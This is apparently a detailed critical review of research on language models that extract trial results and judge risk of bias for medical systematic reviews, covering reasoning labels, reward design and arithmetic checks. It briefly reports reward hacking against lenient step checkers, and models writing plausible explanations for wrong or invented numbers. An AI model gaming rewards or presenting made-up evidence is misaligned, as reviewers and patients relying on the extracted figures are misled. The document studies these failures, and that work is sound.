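| Correct number, incorrect reasoning | The number is right, but the reasoning is wrong, misleading or beside the point | 3 (2.3%) | 13 (9.8%) |
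| Copy without reasoning | The model copied a number from the paper with no steps leading to it | 6 (4.5%) | 0 |
| Hallucinated | The reasoning refers to data, methods or results that aren't in the paper | 5 (3.8%) | 20 (15.2%) |
| Missing reasoning | The model wrote no reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 132 | 132 |

The total of 132 labels is surprising for 30 trials with one outcome each. The most likely explanation is that each label applies to a single number rather than a whole answer. A binary outcome has four numbers and a continuous one has six, so 24 binary and 6 continuous outcomes would give 132 labels.

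If so, one chain of thought can receive several different labels. In the belimumab example, the RL model supports its 22 with a percentage and a table, but its 111 and 113 appear in the answer without explanation. The fine-tuned model got both of those totals right, though its reasoning was about deaths.

The 132 labels provide less evidence than 132 independent labels would, because numbers from the same chain of thought tend to be right or wrong together. For example, the fine-tuned model's 20 hallucinated labels could come from as few as four chains of thought.

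Pronesti and colleagues add up the first two rows and report that the RL model reasoned correctly 61% of the time, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned model. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the output more accurate and the reasoning more traceable. The evidence for better accuracy is reasonably good, but the evidence for better traceability is weak. The RL model had 42 traceable numbers and the fine-tuned model had 34, and a gap of eight could easily be chance.

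The RL model got 81 numbers right with sound reasoning, and the fine-tuned model got 58. A reader could trace 42 of the RL model's numbers (52%) through the written reasoning and 34 of the fine-tuned model's (59%). Most of the RL model's advantage is therefore in numbers that a reader can't trace, of which it had 39 and the fine-tuned model had 24.

This is roughly as expected, since the fine-tuned model learned from explanations that cited sources, while the RL model got no reward for citing one. The same difference could explain why the fine-tuned model never copied a number without giving reasons, and why it made up evidence four times as often as the RL model. It may have learned to cite something even when it had found no evidence.

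### What a sensible explanation is worth

Someone using one of these models doesn't know which numbers are right, so they can't use the labels as the annotators did. The first three rows of the table look alike to them because the reasoning is sensible in all three. They need to know how often sensible reasoning comes with a wrong number.

In the first three rows, 37 of the RL model's 118 numbers were wrong (31%), as were 41 of the fine-tuned model's 99 (41%). Both percentages are rough. If the labels were independent, the plausible range for the RL model would be about 23% to 40%, but they come in clusters, so the real uncertainty is greater.

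But nearly a third is a high error rate, and hardly better than the RL model's rate for all 132 numbers, which is somewhere between 28% and 36%. The exact rate is unknown because the labels don't record how many of the copied and hallucinated numbers happened to be right. So on this evidence, sensible reasoning is almost no help in judging whether a number is correct. Almost 90% of the RL model's numbers came with sensible reasoning, including most of the wrong ones.

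The figures get worse for a reader who doesn't open the paper, because hallucinated reasoning can look sensible until someone checks whether the table it cites exists. If all the hallucinated reasoning looked sensible and all its numbers were wrong, the number would be wrong in 34% of the RL model's sensible-looking reasoning (42 of 123) and 51% of the fine-tuned model's (61 of 119). This is the pessimistic case, since some hallucinated reasoning probably looks absurd, and some of its numbers may have been right by luck.

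A reader who opens the paper is in a better position, but how much better can't be determined from the annotation. The first two labels distinguish traceable reasoning from untraceable reasoning, but the third, for sensible reasoning with a wrong number, covers both. Among the RL model's numbers with sensible, traceable reasoning, the share that is wrong could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the 37 numbers with the third label had a findable source, to 47% (37 of 79), if all of them did. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, and relabelling those 37 numbers by whether their source can be found would show where.

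It would also help to know what kind of errors they were. If a model points to the right row but miscopies the number or fails to round it, anyone who follows the pointer will see the mistake. But when the model copies a number correctly from the wrong row, as it could with the endoscopy row in Hawkey's trial, the number will match, and readers will notice the error only if they already know which result the review wanted.

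### Who did the labelling

Two master's students in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, marked the sources. Both co-authored the paper. For the reasoning labels, Pronesti and colleagues write only that "we" annotated the outputs.

They don't mention any trained medical reviewer taking part. The labels therefore record whether the reasoning looked right to computer scientists who had the correct numbers and their sources to compare it with. Their judgment is probably good enough for deciding whether a table exists or contains 16.2%, but less clearly so for deciding whether the model picked the participant total that a Cochrane reviewer would pick, or the right one of several definitions of remission. Expertise matters most for those last two decisions, so the annotation is weak evidence that the models reason like experts.

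The paper doesn't say whether the annotators knew which model had written what. In the belimumab example, the RL model writes numbered steps and the fine-tuned model writes a paragraph, so the annotators could probably have guessed.

Pronesti and colleagues report one measure of agreement, an F1 score of 0.70, which they call substantial. It covers the earlier task of marking sources, not the reasoning. Each student marked fifteen trials, and the score comes from the five they had in common. (That makes 25 trials, not 30, so perhaps the shared ones were extra.) There is no such figure for the seven labels, some of which call for fine judgement. For example, two careful people could easily disagree about whether an explanation gives "sufficient clues" to find a number.

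The students counted as agreeing on the source of a number if the passages they marked for it overlapped at all. If both marked about the same number of passages, a score of 0.70 means that about 30% of each student's passages had no match in the other's. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in where the passages began and ended and how much context the students included, but such differences shouldn't matter much when any overlap counts. Some of the mismatch may arise because many numbers appear in more than one place. The size of a trial arm, for instance, is often in the abstract, the flow diagram and the heading of every table, so two people can mark different places and both be right.

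### Quotes, page references and highlighting

A chain of thought is a slightly awkward way to show where a number came from, since the source may be hard to find in the text or missing. The alternative is to make the model give a source for every number in a fixed form, such as a page reference, a word-for-word quote or a highlighted passage.

A page reference is the simplest way to show where a number came from, but it leaves most of the searching to the reader, because one page of a trial paper can contain a table with a hundred numbers. It also works only if the software that converts the paper to plain text for the model keeps the page numbers.

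A program can check a quote by searching the paper for the exact words. If they aren't there, the model made them up or altered them. This check would catch much of the hallucinated reasoning in the annotation and would take very little computation. Software can also highlight the quote on the page, so that the reader can see it in context without searching.

Finding a quote in the paper proves only that the words are there. This is a serious limitation for tables, where a quote such as "8 (34.8%)" is useless without its row and column headings. A small number like 8 probably appears dozens of times in a paper of 12,000 tokens, so software that highlights the first match may well highlight the wrong one. A useful quote from a table has to include the row name, the arm name and, if there is more than one, the time point.

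Numbers that the reviewer has to calculate are even harder to trace. No quote can contain the belimumab count if the paper prints only percentages, and a program that searched for "17" or "18" might well find one somewhere in the paper and treat it as support. The model would have to quote the percentage and the participant total separately and then state the calculation, as in the two lines of arithmetic above. The human annotators could similarly link one number to several passages, and a model that had to fill in the same form would at least have had to write 111 before 17.

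*SEVA* shows that a model's skill at pointing to evidence can differ from its skill at judging claims. Its small fact-checking model, with 3 billion parameters, decides whether a source document supports a claim. The model first pairs each part of the claim with a passage in the source and marks the pair as a match, a mismatch or not found. It then explains its reasoning step by step and gives a verdict. If it rejects a claim, it also names the type of error, and several of the types have close equivalents in evidence extraction. Swapping one entity for another is like taking a number from the wrong trial arm, and shifting the time is like using the wrong follow-up visit.

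Reinforcement learning raised the model's score for pairing claims with passages from 0.917 to 0.997, out of a maximum of 1. Its verdicts improved much less, with their F1 score rising from 64.9 to 69.0 on a benchmark of 1,590 claims. Two larger models that give a verdict with no evidence scored 81.2 and about 84 on the same benchmark.

The pairing score is near-perfect partly because training rewarded the model for pairing. The researchers attribute the gap in verdicts to data, since they trained on about 5,000 examples and one of the larger models had 57,000. They may be right, and these were general claims, not trial results. Still, a reader who saw such well-matched passages would probably expect better verdicts than the model gave.

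The "not found" mark could be useful for trial papers, because Pronesti and colleagues' model has no "not reported" option. Every field in its answer format requires a number, so a model that can't find one has to break the format or guess, and it may then write a sensible explanation for the guess.

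## Can the reasoning steps be checked by rules?

Rules can check some of the reasoning steps. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from a model's answers to set questions, and whether two numbers are consistent. It can't check whether an answer about a trial is right unless somebody has already worked out the right answer. The most ambitious attempt to train a model on checkable steps concerns another part of a reviewer's job, judging how far to trust a trial's result.

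### Risk of bias as a decision tree

Risk of bias is a structured judgement of how far flaws in a trial's design or conduct could distort its result. Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, covers five domains: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, reviewers answer set questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm then turns the answers into a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes this judgement as a proposal, which reviewers should verify and can override if they give a reason.

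In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti and colleagues use a simpler version. For randomisation, it has four questions with two possible answers each, and the first worrying answer decides the judgement:

| Question | Worrying answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper report how the trial was randomised? | Not reported | Moderate risk |
| Was the method random? | Non-random | High risk |
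| Could anyone predict the sequence? | Predictable | Moderate risk |
| Is there an imbalance between the arms at the start? | Likely | High risk |

If none of the answers is worrying, the risk is low.

The worked example is Hawkey's stem cell trial. Its annotation records that a computer generated the allocation sequence, so the method is reported and random. Sealed, opaque envelopes hid the next assignment, so the sequence was unpredictable. The arms were balanced in age, sex and disease severity. Together, these answers lead to a judgement of low risk of bias. If the doctors had alternated patients between the arms, the path would have ended at the second question, whether the method was random, with a judgement of high risk.

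The path is easy to check once the answers are fixed, but choosing the answers takes judgement. A paper that doesn't describe its randomisation gets "moderate" under the simplified rule. Under Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance 2019* (2019), a reviewer can answer "probably yes" to whether the sequence was random if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and the journal had a strict word limit. Reviewers often face such gaps. The guidance cites a review in which 45% of trials in journals that endorsed a reporting standard adequately reported how they concealed the sequence, compared with 22% in other journals.

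Missing data are even harder to check by rules. The simplified version has the model label the amount as "none", "low" or "high", but Higgins and colleagues write that there is no sensible threshold. In their example, an arm has 1,000 participants, and the investigators know the outcomes of 900, of whom 18 (2%) died. If 20 of the other 100 also died, the true death rate is 3.8%, nearly double, although only 10% of the data are missing.

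Human reviewers often disagree about these answers. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared Cochrane's published judgements on 46 trials with those of three experienced reviewers and found significant differences. Language models seem to do better when the trial's paper states the answer. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites accuracy above 85% on a modified version of Cochrane's older tool, which relies on finding explicit text, and poorer results on RoB 2.

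### Rewarding each step

Pronesti and colleagues again trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, using 16 attempts at each question. The prompt lists the questions for a domain and the allowed answers. The model writes some reasoning under each question, picks an answer, and ends with a judgement. An outcome reward scores only the judgement, while a process reward scores the steps. The researchers combined the two:

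score = Σ (w₁ × question + w₂ × answer) + judgement

The sum runs over the steps. At each step, "question" is 1 if the model addresses the right question, and "answer" is 1 if it gives the right answer. "Judgement" is 1 if the final risk level is right. The researchers set the weights w₁ and w₂ in advance. They call the result a *verifiable* process reward because a program can calculate it by exact comparison.

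The model can earn the points for questions by copying the list in its prompt, so the answers matter more. Suppose the questions are worth 1 point in total, the answers another, and the final risk judgment a third. If the model wrongly writes that Hawkey's sequence was predictable but gets everything else right, including "low risk", it scores 1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75. But a predictable sequence implies moderate risk, and if the model draws that conclusion from its mistake, it scores only 1.75.

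The formula has no term for coherence between the steps and the judgement, so after a wrong step it rewards the model for contradicting itself. A model that gets every step and the judgement right will still be coherent, as long as the answer key is coherent.

Pronesti and colleagues also prove that training with this reward favours correct reasoning on average. Suppose a share *p* of the attempts are correct, with a mean score of μ₁, and the rest have a mean score of μ₂. The overall mean is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂, and the correct attempts beat it by

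(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₂)

This is positive whenever μ₁ is greater than μ₂, but the proof assumes that μ₁ is greater, meaning the score already favours correct reasoning. Any reward with that property would satisfy the theorem, including a plain outcome reward, which the researchers treat as a special case. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer rewards for steps.

### Who wrote the answer key

The program that scores the steps compares the model's answers with a stored key, without checking the trial paper, so the reward is only as accurate as the key. Cochrane's reviewers supplied the final judgements in the key, but Llama 3.1 405B wrote the answers for the individual steps. As with the extraction examples, its prompt included the correct result, this time with an instruction to "justify the ground truth value".

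The rules make the steps less informative than they look. Four questions with two possible answers each give 16 combinations, and only one leads to a low-risk judgement. Once Llama has the low-risk judgement for Hawkey's trial, it can fill in all four answers without reading the paper. For a low-risk trial, rewarding the steps therefore mostly repeats the reward for the judgement.

Llama may also have had to generate reasoning paths that no reviewer took. Pronesti and colleagues describe their decision rules as those of RoB 2, but six of their nine domains match Cochrane's older tool, which had no algorithm. Reviewers probably used that tool to make many of the published judgements. Other judgements may rest on information from the trial investigators that isn't in their paper.

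The researchers checked the key on only 20 examples. Two master's students in natural language processing found that every example followed a valid path and that 96.7% of the answers were right. Each example has three or four steps, so probably two of the 60 to 80 answers were wrong. If those two were in different examples, 10% of the examples contained an error, but with so few examples the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

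*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends testing a step checker's errors before training a model against it. In its experiments with small models, lenient checkers led to reward hacking, where the model learns to score well without doing the task properly, while overly strict ones only weakened the training. A larger check of Llama's key by trained reviewers who haven't seen the published judgement would show how far it errs towards leniency or strictness.

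### What the step rewards added

The model was more accurate with rewards for steps. These are the percentages of judgements that matched the published ones on three test sets:

| Model | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 32.9 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 45.1 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome reward | 81.5 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
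| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome and process rewards | 87.9 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.4 | 59.4 | 52.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. The process reward added another 6.4 points on CochraneForest, or about 118 of 1,846 judgements, but only 2.1 points on the Cochrane part of RoBBR, a separate benchmark. With DAPO, a variant of the training method, it added 2.4 points on CochraneForest. Some of these gains may come from the more finely graded score rather than from better reasoning, because a finer score produces fewer ties, which provide no signal in group-relative training.

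Accuracy falls to 60.7% on reviews from outside Cochrane. The gain there is still 3.9 points, and Pronesti and colleagues take these results as evidence that the benefits generalise. But a model whose judgements differ from the published ones about two times in five isn't ready to work alone. The switch to non-Cochrane reviews can't explain the whole fall, because the model reaches only 65.2% on RoBBR's Cochrane reviews, even though its training data included 774 examples from that part of the benchmark.

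The published judgements may be partly to blame. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* notes that researchers often misinterpret RoB 2's rules, and that most reviews outside Cochrane still use the older tool. In the user study of AutoForest, the group's tool for producing forest plots, clinical experts working by hand matched the published judgements only 69% of the time.

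When Pronesti and colleagues removed the outcome reward and kept only the process reward, accuracy on CochraneForest was 40.2%, barely better than without training. They conclude that rewards for steps aren't enough on their own. But 40.2% is the accuracy of the judgements the model wrote, which weren't rewarded in this version. The prompt they print doesn't include the decision rule, so the model had little chance to learn how answers to the questions lead to judgements. Its answers may have been much better than its judgements. Applying the rule to those answers and scoring the results would test this, but they don't report doing so.

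They also tried learned step judges, which are language models that score each step. One was GPT-OSS, a general model from OpenAI, and the other was Med-PRM, which its developers trained to score medical reasoning. Both versions kept the outcome reward. The text of the paper has these judges substantially improving on training with the outcome reward alone, but its table has the opposite:

| Training on CochraneForest | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
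|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 81.5 | 70.2 |
| With GPT-OSS as step judge | 78.2 | 56.1 |
| With Med-PRM as step judge | 76.8 | 53.4 |
| With the stored key | 87.9 | 76.7 |

Macro-F1, which gives the three risk levels equal weight however rare they are, fell much further than accuracy, so the judges probably reduced performance most on the less common levels. If the table is right, using a learned judge was worse than using no process reward.

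This fits with evidence from mathematics. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a learned judge's scores matched correctness reasonably well on easier problems, but many correct solutions to harder problems got low scores. When they trained a model directly on such scores, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat. They therefore use the judge only when every attempt in a group has the wrong final answer. *PRIME* also found that the better a checker was at assessing solutions, the more a model gained from training with it, in a nearly linear relationship.

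A stored key has an advantage because a model can't raise its score by writing more persuasively. But the key still relies on judgments Llama made before the training, and it includes Llama's mistakes.

### Do the judgements follow from the steps?

Pronesti and colleagues measured coherence by putting each model's answers through the decision rule and comparing the result with the judgement it wrote. They also report "coherent accuracy", which by their formula is the percentage of all judgements that are both coherent and correct:

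| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Coherent and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome and process rewards | 87.9 | 89.5 | 75.0 |
| The same, trained with DAPO | 79.2 | 80.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.4 | 50.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.1 | 36.2 | 28.5 |

The numbers in the first row can't all be right. If 89.5% of the judgements are coherent, 10.5% aren't. Even if all the incoherent judgements were correct, total accuracy could be at most 75.0 + 10.5 = 85.5%, not 87.9%. The text describes coherent accuracy differently, as accuracy among the coherent judgements only, which lowers the maximum to about 78%. The numbers may come from different training runs, or one may be a misprint. In the abstract published with the conference version in July 2026, Pronesti and colleagues still claim substantially higher coherence, but they give no figures that would resolve the discrepancy.

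The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the trained and untrained models, so training very likely improved coherence. But the comparison disadvantages the untrained models, which were given the questions and the allowed answers but apparently not the rule for turning answers into a judgement. A model that called a predictable sequence high risk would count as incoherent, although a reasonable reviewer might agree with it.

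Llama's results suggest that breaking this rule isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. If the accuracy and coherence figures describe the same answers, Llama was right 53% of the time when its judgement followed the rule and 84% of the time when it didn't.

A simpler way to get coherence is to have ordinary code draw the conclusion, as Pronesti and colleagues did in AutoForest. In the standard version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each RoB 2 domain directly. When it instead answered RoB 2's own questions and code applied the official algorithms to its answers, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 70.8% without any training. The test used 56 trials, so if each had five judgements, about 26 more of the 280 were correct.

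The model had more specific questions to answer, though, and it also no longer had to apply the rule. Having Claude answer the questions and then write its own judgement would separate the effects of these two changes. Either way, the judgement now always follows from the answers, and a reader who disagrees can change an answer and rerun the rule.

The code will also apply its rules to a badly posed question. AutoForest's prompt has the model identify whether "the study" uses an intention-to-treat approach, which estimates the effect of being assigned a treatment, or a per-protocol one, which estimates the effect of sticking to it. The answer determines which questions the model answers about deviations from the intended treatment. But Higgins and colleagues leave this choice to the people writing the review, since it depends on what they want to know. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates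 a checker's errors from errors in the specification it follows, and notes that a better checker fixes only the first kind.

### Scoring the steps of medical calculations

Medical calculators are a closer parallel to evidence extraction, because a model has to find values in a patient's notes, choose the right formula and do the arithmetic. MedCalc-Bench, the best-known benchmark, covers 55 calculators, such as those that estimate kidney function. An equation's result counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference.

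In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases and scored the other 940 step by step. A case counted as correct only if the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer were all right. Under this scoring, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

Some of that 19-point drop reflects bad reasoning that was missed when only the final answer was checked. But Wang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance, requiring an answer such as 10.65 to be within 0.005 of the correct value, which would lower the score even if the reasoning were perfect.

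Another language model did the scoring. On 46 questions, it agreed with human experts more often than the human annotators agreed with one another, except on extraction. That exception is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to check numbers taken from trial papers. A program can check arithmetic by redoing the calculation, without a language model.

Wang and colleagues used this in a second system, which looks up the formula and has the model write code for the calculation. On equations, the system raised GPT-4o's score from 43.9% to 64.4% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's from 38.1% to 74.5%. It helped GPT-4o less with scoring rules, where points depend on clinical findings such as fluid in the abdomen. GPT-4o's score on these rose from 43.1% to 51.0% with the system, but to 62.2% when it was shown a single worked example. Code can add up the points, but the model still has to determine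 whether "trace" fluid counts as fluid.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found errors in the benchmark's answer key and argues that the test mainly measures whether models remember formulas and can do decimal arithmetic. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) therefore uses a corrected version. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) is a larger benchmark with 2,268 cases. It also evaluates the steps and includes problems that need several calculators.

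### Arithmetic checks for trial numbers

Similar checks could catch some errors in evidence extraction. The simplest is to check that an event count isn't larger than the participant total. This takes almost no effort, but it would miss many errors, including the fine-tuned model's invented figures of 10 of 111 and 5 of 113 in the belimumab trial.

If a paper gives a percentage, a better check is whether the event count divided by the participant total rounds to it. This would have automatically caught the RL model's error in the same trial, because 17 of 111 is 15.3%, not the reported 16.2%. When the percentage has one decimal place, only one event count can match it in any arm of fewer than 1,000 people. But the check needs the percentage in a separate field, and AutoForest's answer format has fields only for events and totals. The check also misses errors when the wrong numbers still give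 the reported percentage. If the model had also extracted the wrong participant total, 105, its 17 events would have passed.

A program can also check the totals. Hawkey's arms had 23 and 22 patients, which add up to the 45 he randomised. In many trials, the totals for an outcome add up to less than the number randomised because people dropped out, or because the trial had other arms that the review doesn't use. The program should therefore compare each arm's total with the number randomised to that arm, then check whether the reported dropouts explain the difference.

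A program can also recompute the effect from the extracted numbers and compare it with the one in the paper. Swapping the arms in Hawkey's trial would turn a risk ratio of 3.83 into 0.26. In the Dicker trial, entering standard errors as standard deviations leaves the estimate at 2.14 eggs but shrinks the interval from 1.34–2.94 to 2.03–2.25. A program would detect the difference if the trial paper gave its own interval. But trial papers often report odds ratios, or effects adjusted for differences between patients, and these won't match the recomputed effect even when every extracted number is right.

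The Dicker row, on eggs per woman, also has an odd mean. Eggs come in whole numbers, so the mean multiplied by the number of women should be close to a whole number. This works for the 51 controls, where 157 eggs give the reported mean of 3.08. But no whole number of eggs gives the reported mean of 5.22 for the other 48 women, since 250 eggs give 5.21 and 251 give 5.23. The investigators may have rounded carelessly, the mean may cover several treatment cycles, or somebody may have copied a number wrongly. A failed check can show a reviewer where to look but not who made the mistake, and this row comes from a published review of the kind that supplies the answer keys.

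Pronesti and colleagues don't report using any of these checks on extracted numbers. A good first test would be to run them on the 37 numbers that the RL model got wrong despite sensible reasoning. If the checks caught most of these errors, sensible reasoning that also passed the checks would be much stronger evidence that a number is correct than sensible reasoning alone.

Using the checks as a reward would be riskier, because a model that writes both the count and the percentage can make them agree by inventing the percentage. To catch this, the program would also have to find that percentage in the paper, in the right row and column.

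### What no rule settles

Arithmetic checks can't show whether a number answers the review's question. A model that took Hawkey's numbers from the endoscopy row instead of the activity index row would pass every check above, because the two rows contain the same counts.

Reviewers can turn part of this problem into a rule by deciding more in advance. If they define remission as "CDAI below 150 over the last three months", a program can check whether the row heading quoted by the model matches. A person still has to decide whether that definition is right for the review and whether a trial with a slightly different cut-off or time point is close enough to include.

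Choosing the participant total is similar. For reviews of the effect of assigning a treatment, Higgins and colleagues rank the analyses that reviewers should use. The first choice is an analysis of everyone randomised, in the groups to which they were assigned. The second choice leaves out only people with missing outcomes, and the last is an analysis of people who took the treatment or stuck to it. A program could easily apply this ranking if papers labelled their analyses reliably, but trial authors use "intention-to-treat" inconsistently, so the model has to work out from the methods section who was counted.

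## Does step-by-step reasoning make extraction more accurate?

In the largest test so far, asking language models to work step by step usually made them slightly less accurate on clinical text. There is little evidence on extracting numbers from trial papers, but it weakly suggests that step-by-step reasoning helps. Pronesti and colleagues got somewhat better results from fine-tuning on explanations than on answers alone.

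### 95 models and 87 tasks

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosis, extraction, question answering and summarising, and the texts were patient records, case reports and online consultations, not trial papers. Each model did each task twice, once with a prompt that demanded only the answer and once with a prompt that told it to solve the task "in a step-by-step fashion" and give a detailed analysis before answering.

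Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) scored lower when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o fell by 3.5 points, from 44.2 to 40.7, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell by 2.1. Qwen2.5-7B, which Pronesti and colleagues used for their training, fell by 1.1. The other 13 gained, but ten of them by less than a point and none by more than 2.2.

Wu and colleagues tried four more pairs of prompts on four of the models, and asking for steps lowered the score every time, so the exact wording of the original prompt doesn't explain the drop. Two of the new prompts asked for expert-like reasoning, "like a clinical expert" or "as a clinician would". These two lowered the four models' scores by about 2.2 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the original prompt. Mentioning expertise may have helped a little, but the models still did better when they weren't asked for steps.

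The scores are hard to apply to extraction, though. Each one averages accuracy, F1 and a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a fall of 3.5 points doesn't mean 3.5% more wrong answers. Wu and colleagues don't break the results down by type of task, so the effect on extraction alone is unknown. Some of the loss may also come from formatting errors. For one analysis, they kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when asked to reason step by step, which suggests that some models fell short of that rate.

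They also conclude that weaker models lose more, which is true as a percentage of their score but not in points. The weakest fifth of the models lost 9.9% of their score, and the strongest fifth lost 5.8%. Because the weakest fifth started with lower scores, they lost only about 1.7 points, compared with about 2.4 for the strongest.

### What failed chains have in common

Longer chains of thought were associated with larger drops in score relative to direct answers. Wu and colleagues sorted cases by chain length for four models and compared the chain-of-thought scores with the direct-answer scores on the same cases. Both scores fell as the chains got longer, presumably because models write more about hard cases. But the gap between them also grew, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 22% for MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model.

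Each extra step adds a chance of error, which could explain why longer chains were less accurate. If each step were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step chain would be entirely right only 82% of the time. However, the models chose how much to write, and they may have written more when they were already confused. Setting the length at random would help to separate these explanations.

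*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) gives a more detailed count for MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Over 4,183 medical questions, asking the model to reason step by step turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 238 correct answers, or 5.7 percentage points. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

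Wu and colleagues used software to find the medical concepts in each source text and counted how many of them the reasoning chain mentioned. When the chain mentioned more of them, scores were higher and writing out the steps lowered scores less. Direct answers to the same cases also scored higher, so some of these cases were probably easier.

Numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were over-represented in the failed chains. Wu and colleagues had first removed every word that also appeared in the source text, so the remaining numbers were ones that the model had calculated, converted or made up. In the belimumab example, the filter would have removed the 16.2% that the model copied from the table but kept the 17.98 that it calculated. For evidence extraction, the finding is therefore a warning about derived and invented numbers and has little bearing on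 copied ones.

To classify the errors, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 judge the chains that four models wrote when predicting deaths and diagnosing diseases:

| Error in the chain | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

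A clinical expert checked 200 randomly chosen judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the errors that o3 flagged. That figure doesn't cover errors that o3 missed. The expert also noticed models treating a patient's past conditions as current, which resembles taking a trial result from the wrong time point.

### Models that think without being asked

DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models think before they answer even when the prompt forbids an explanation. For them, Wu and colleagues were really comparing thinking with thinking plus a written analysis. The Qwen3 models are more informative, because users can switch their thinking off. These are the scores for four of them:

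| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, steps requested | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Wu and colleagues tested eight Qwen3 models with built-in thinking on and off. When the prompt asked only for the answer, all eight scored higher with thinking on, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Extra analysis in the reply usually lowered their scores, but the gains from built-in thinking show that it's too broad to say chain of thought fails on clinical text.

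Training may explain the difference, because developers of reasoning models reward thinking that leads to right answers, whereas an instruction to show the steps only changes what the model writes. If so, the steps that most improve accuracy may not be the ones a reader asks for.

But even built-in thinking doesn't always help. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking didn't improve their accuracy and often reduced it, and it took more than 100 times as long.

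### Training with and without explanations

Pronesti and colleagues made the most direct comparison for numbers from trials. Their small model reached the right conclusion for 74.5% of CochraneForest results when trained on explanations, and for 71.2% when trained on answers alone.

The 3.3-point gap is about 24 of the 725 results. Pronesti and colleagues report only one figure for each version, so some or all of the gap could be due to chance. They also don't report how often the answers-only version got every number right, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved the extraction itself.

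General reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on the same task. Pronesti and colleagues tested distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. At 7 billion parameters, the distilled model reached the right conclusion for 59.7% of results, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary Qwen2.5. At 14 billion, the figures were 65.4% and 76.2%. On Yun's trials, the larger distilled model got every number right 11.2% of the time, compared with 28.6% for its ordinary counterpart.

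Pronesti and colleagues conclude that general reasoning ability isn't enough without training on the task. That may be right, but distillation changed more than whether the models reason step by step. It may also have made them worse at reading long papers or filling in a fixed format. In addition, DeepSeek built the 7B model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using these models, but much weaker evidence against step-by-step reasoning.

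Pronesti and colleagues' best model, which learned by reinforcement learning, scored 81.6%. They changed only the reward and never compared this model with one that got the same reward for correct numbers but wrote no reasoning. One more training run would provide that comparison. If the model without written reasoning also scored about 81%, the written steps would be adding almost nothing to accuracy.

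### Judging statements about trials

Step-by-step reasoning helped much more in a related task, deciding whether a section of a clinical trial report supports or contradicts a statement. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini's F1 score on this task was 0.643 when it answered directly and 0.800 when it reasoned step by step.

This is an easier setting than extraction, because the model gets the relevant section and has only two possible answers. But it needs some of the same skills, and an expert labelled each statement by the kinds of reasoning it required. Here are four of the six kinds, with the average for four small models alongside GPT-4o-mini:

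| Kind of reasoning | GPT-4o-mini, direct | GPT-4o-mini, steps | Small models, direct | Small models, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two stated numbers | 0.634 | 0.824 | 0.560 | 0.629 |
| Deriving a number | 0.623 | 0.810 | 0.523 | 0.552 |
| Matching equivalent wording | 0.619 | 0.778 | 0.543 | 0.588 |
| Looking for expected evidence | 0.618 | 0.809 | 0.543 | 0.562 |

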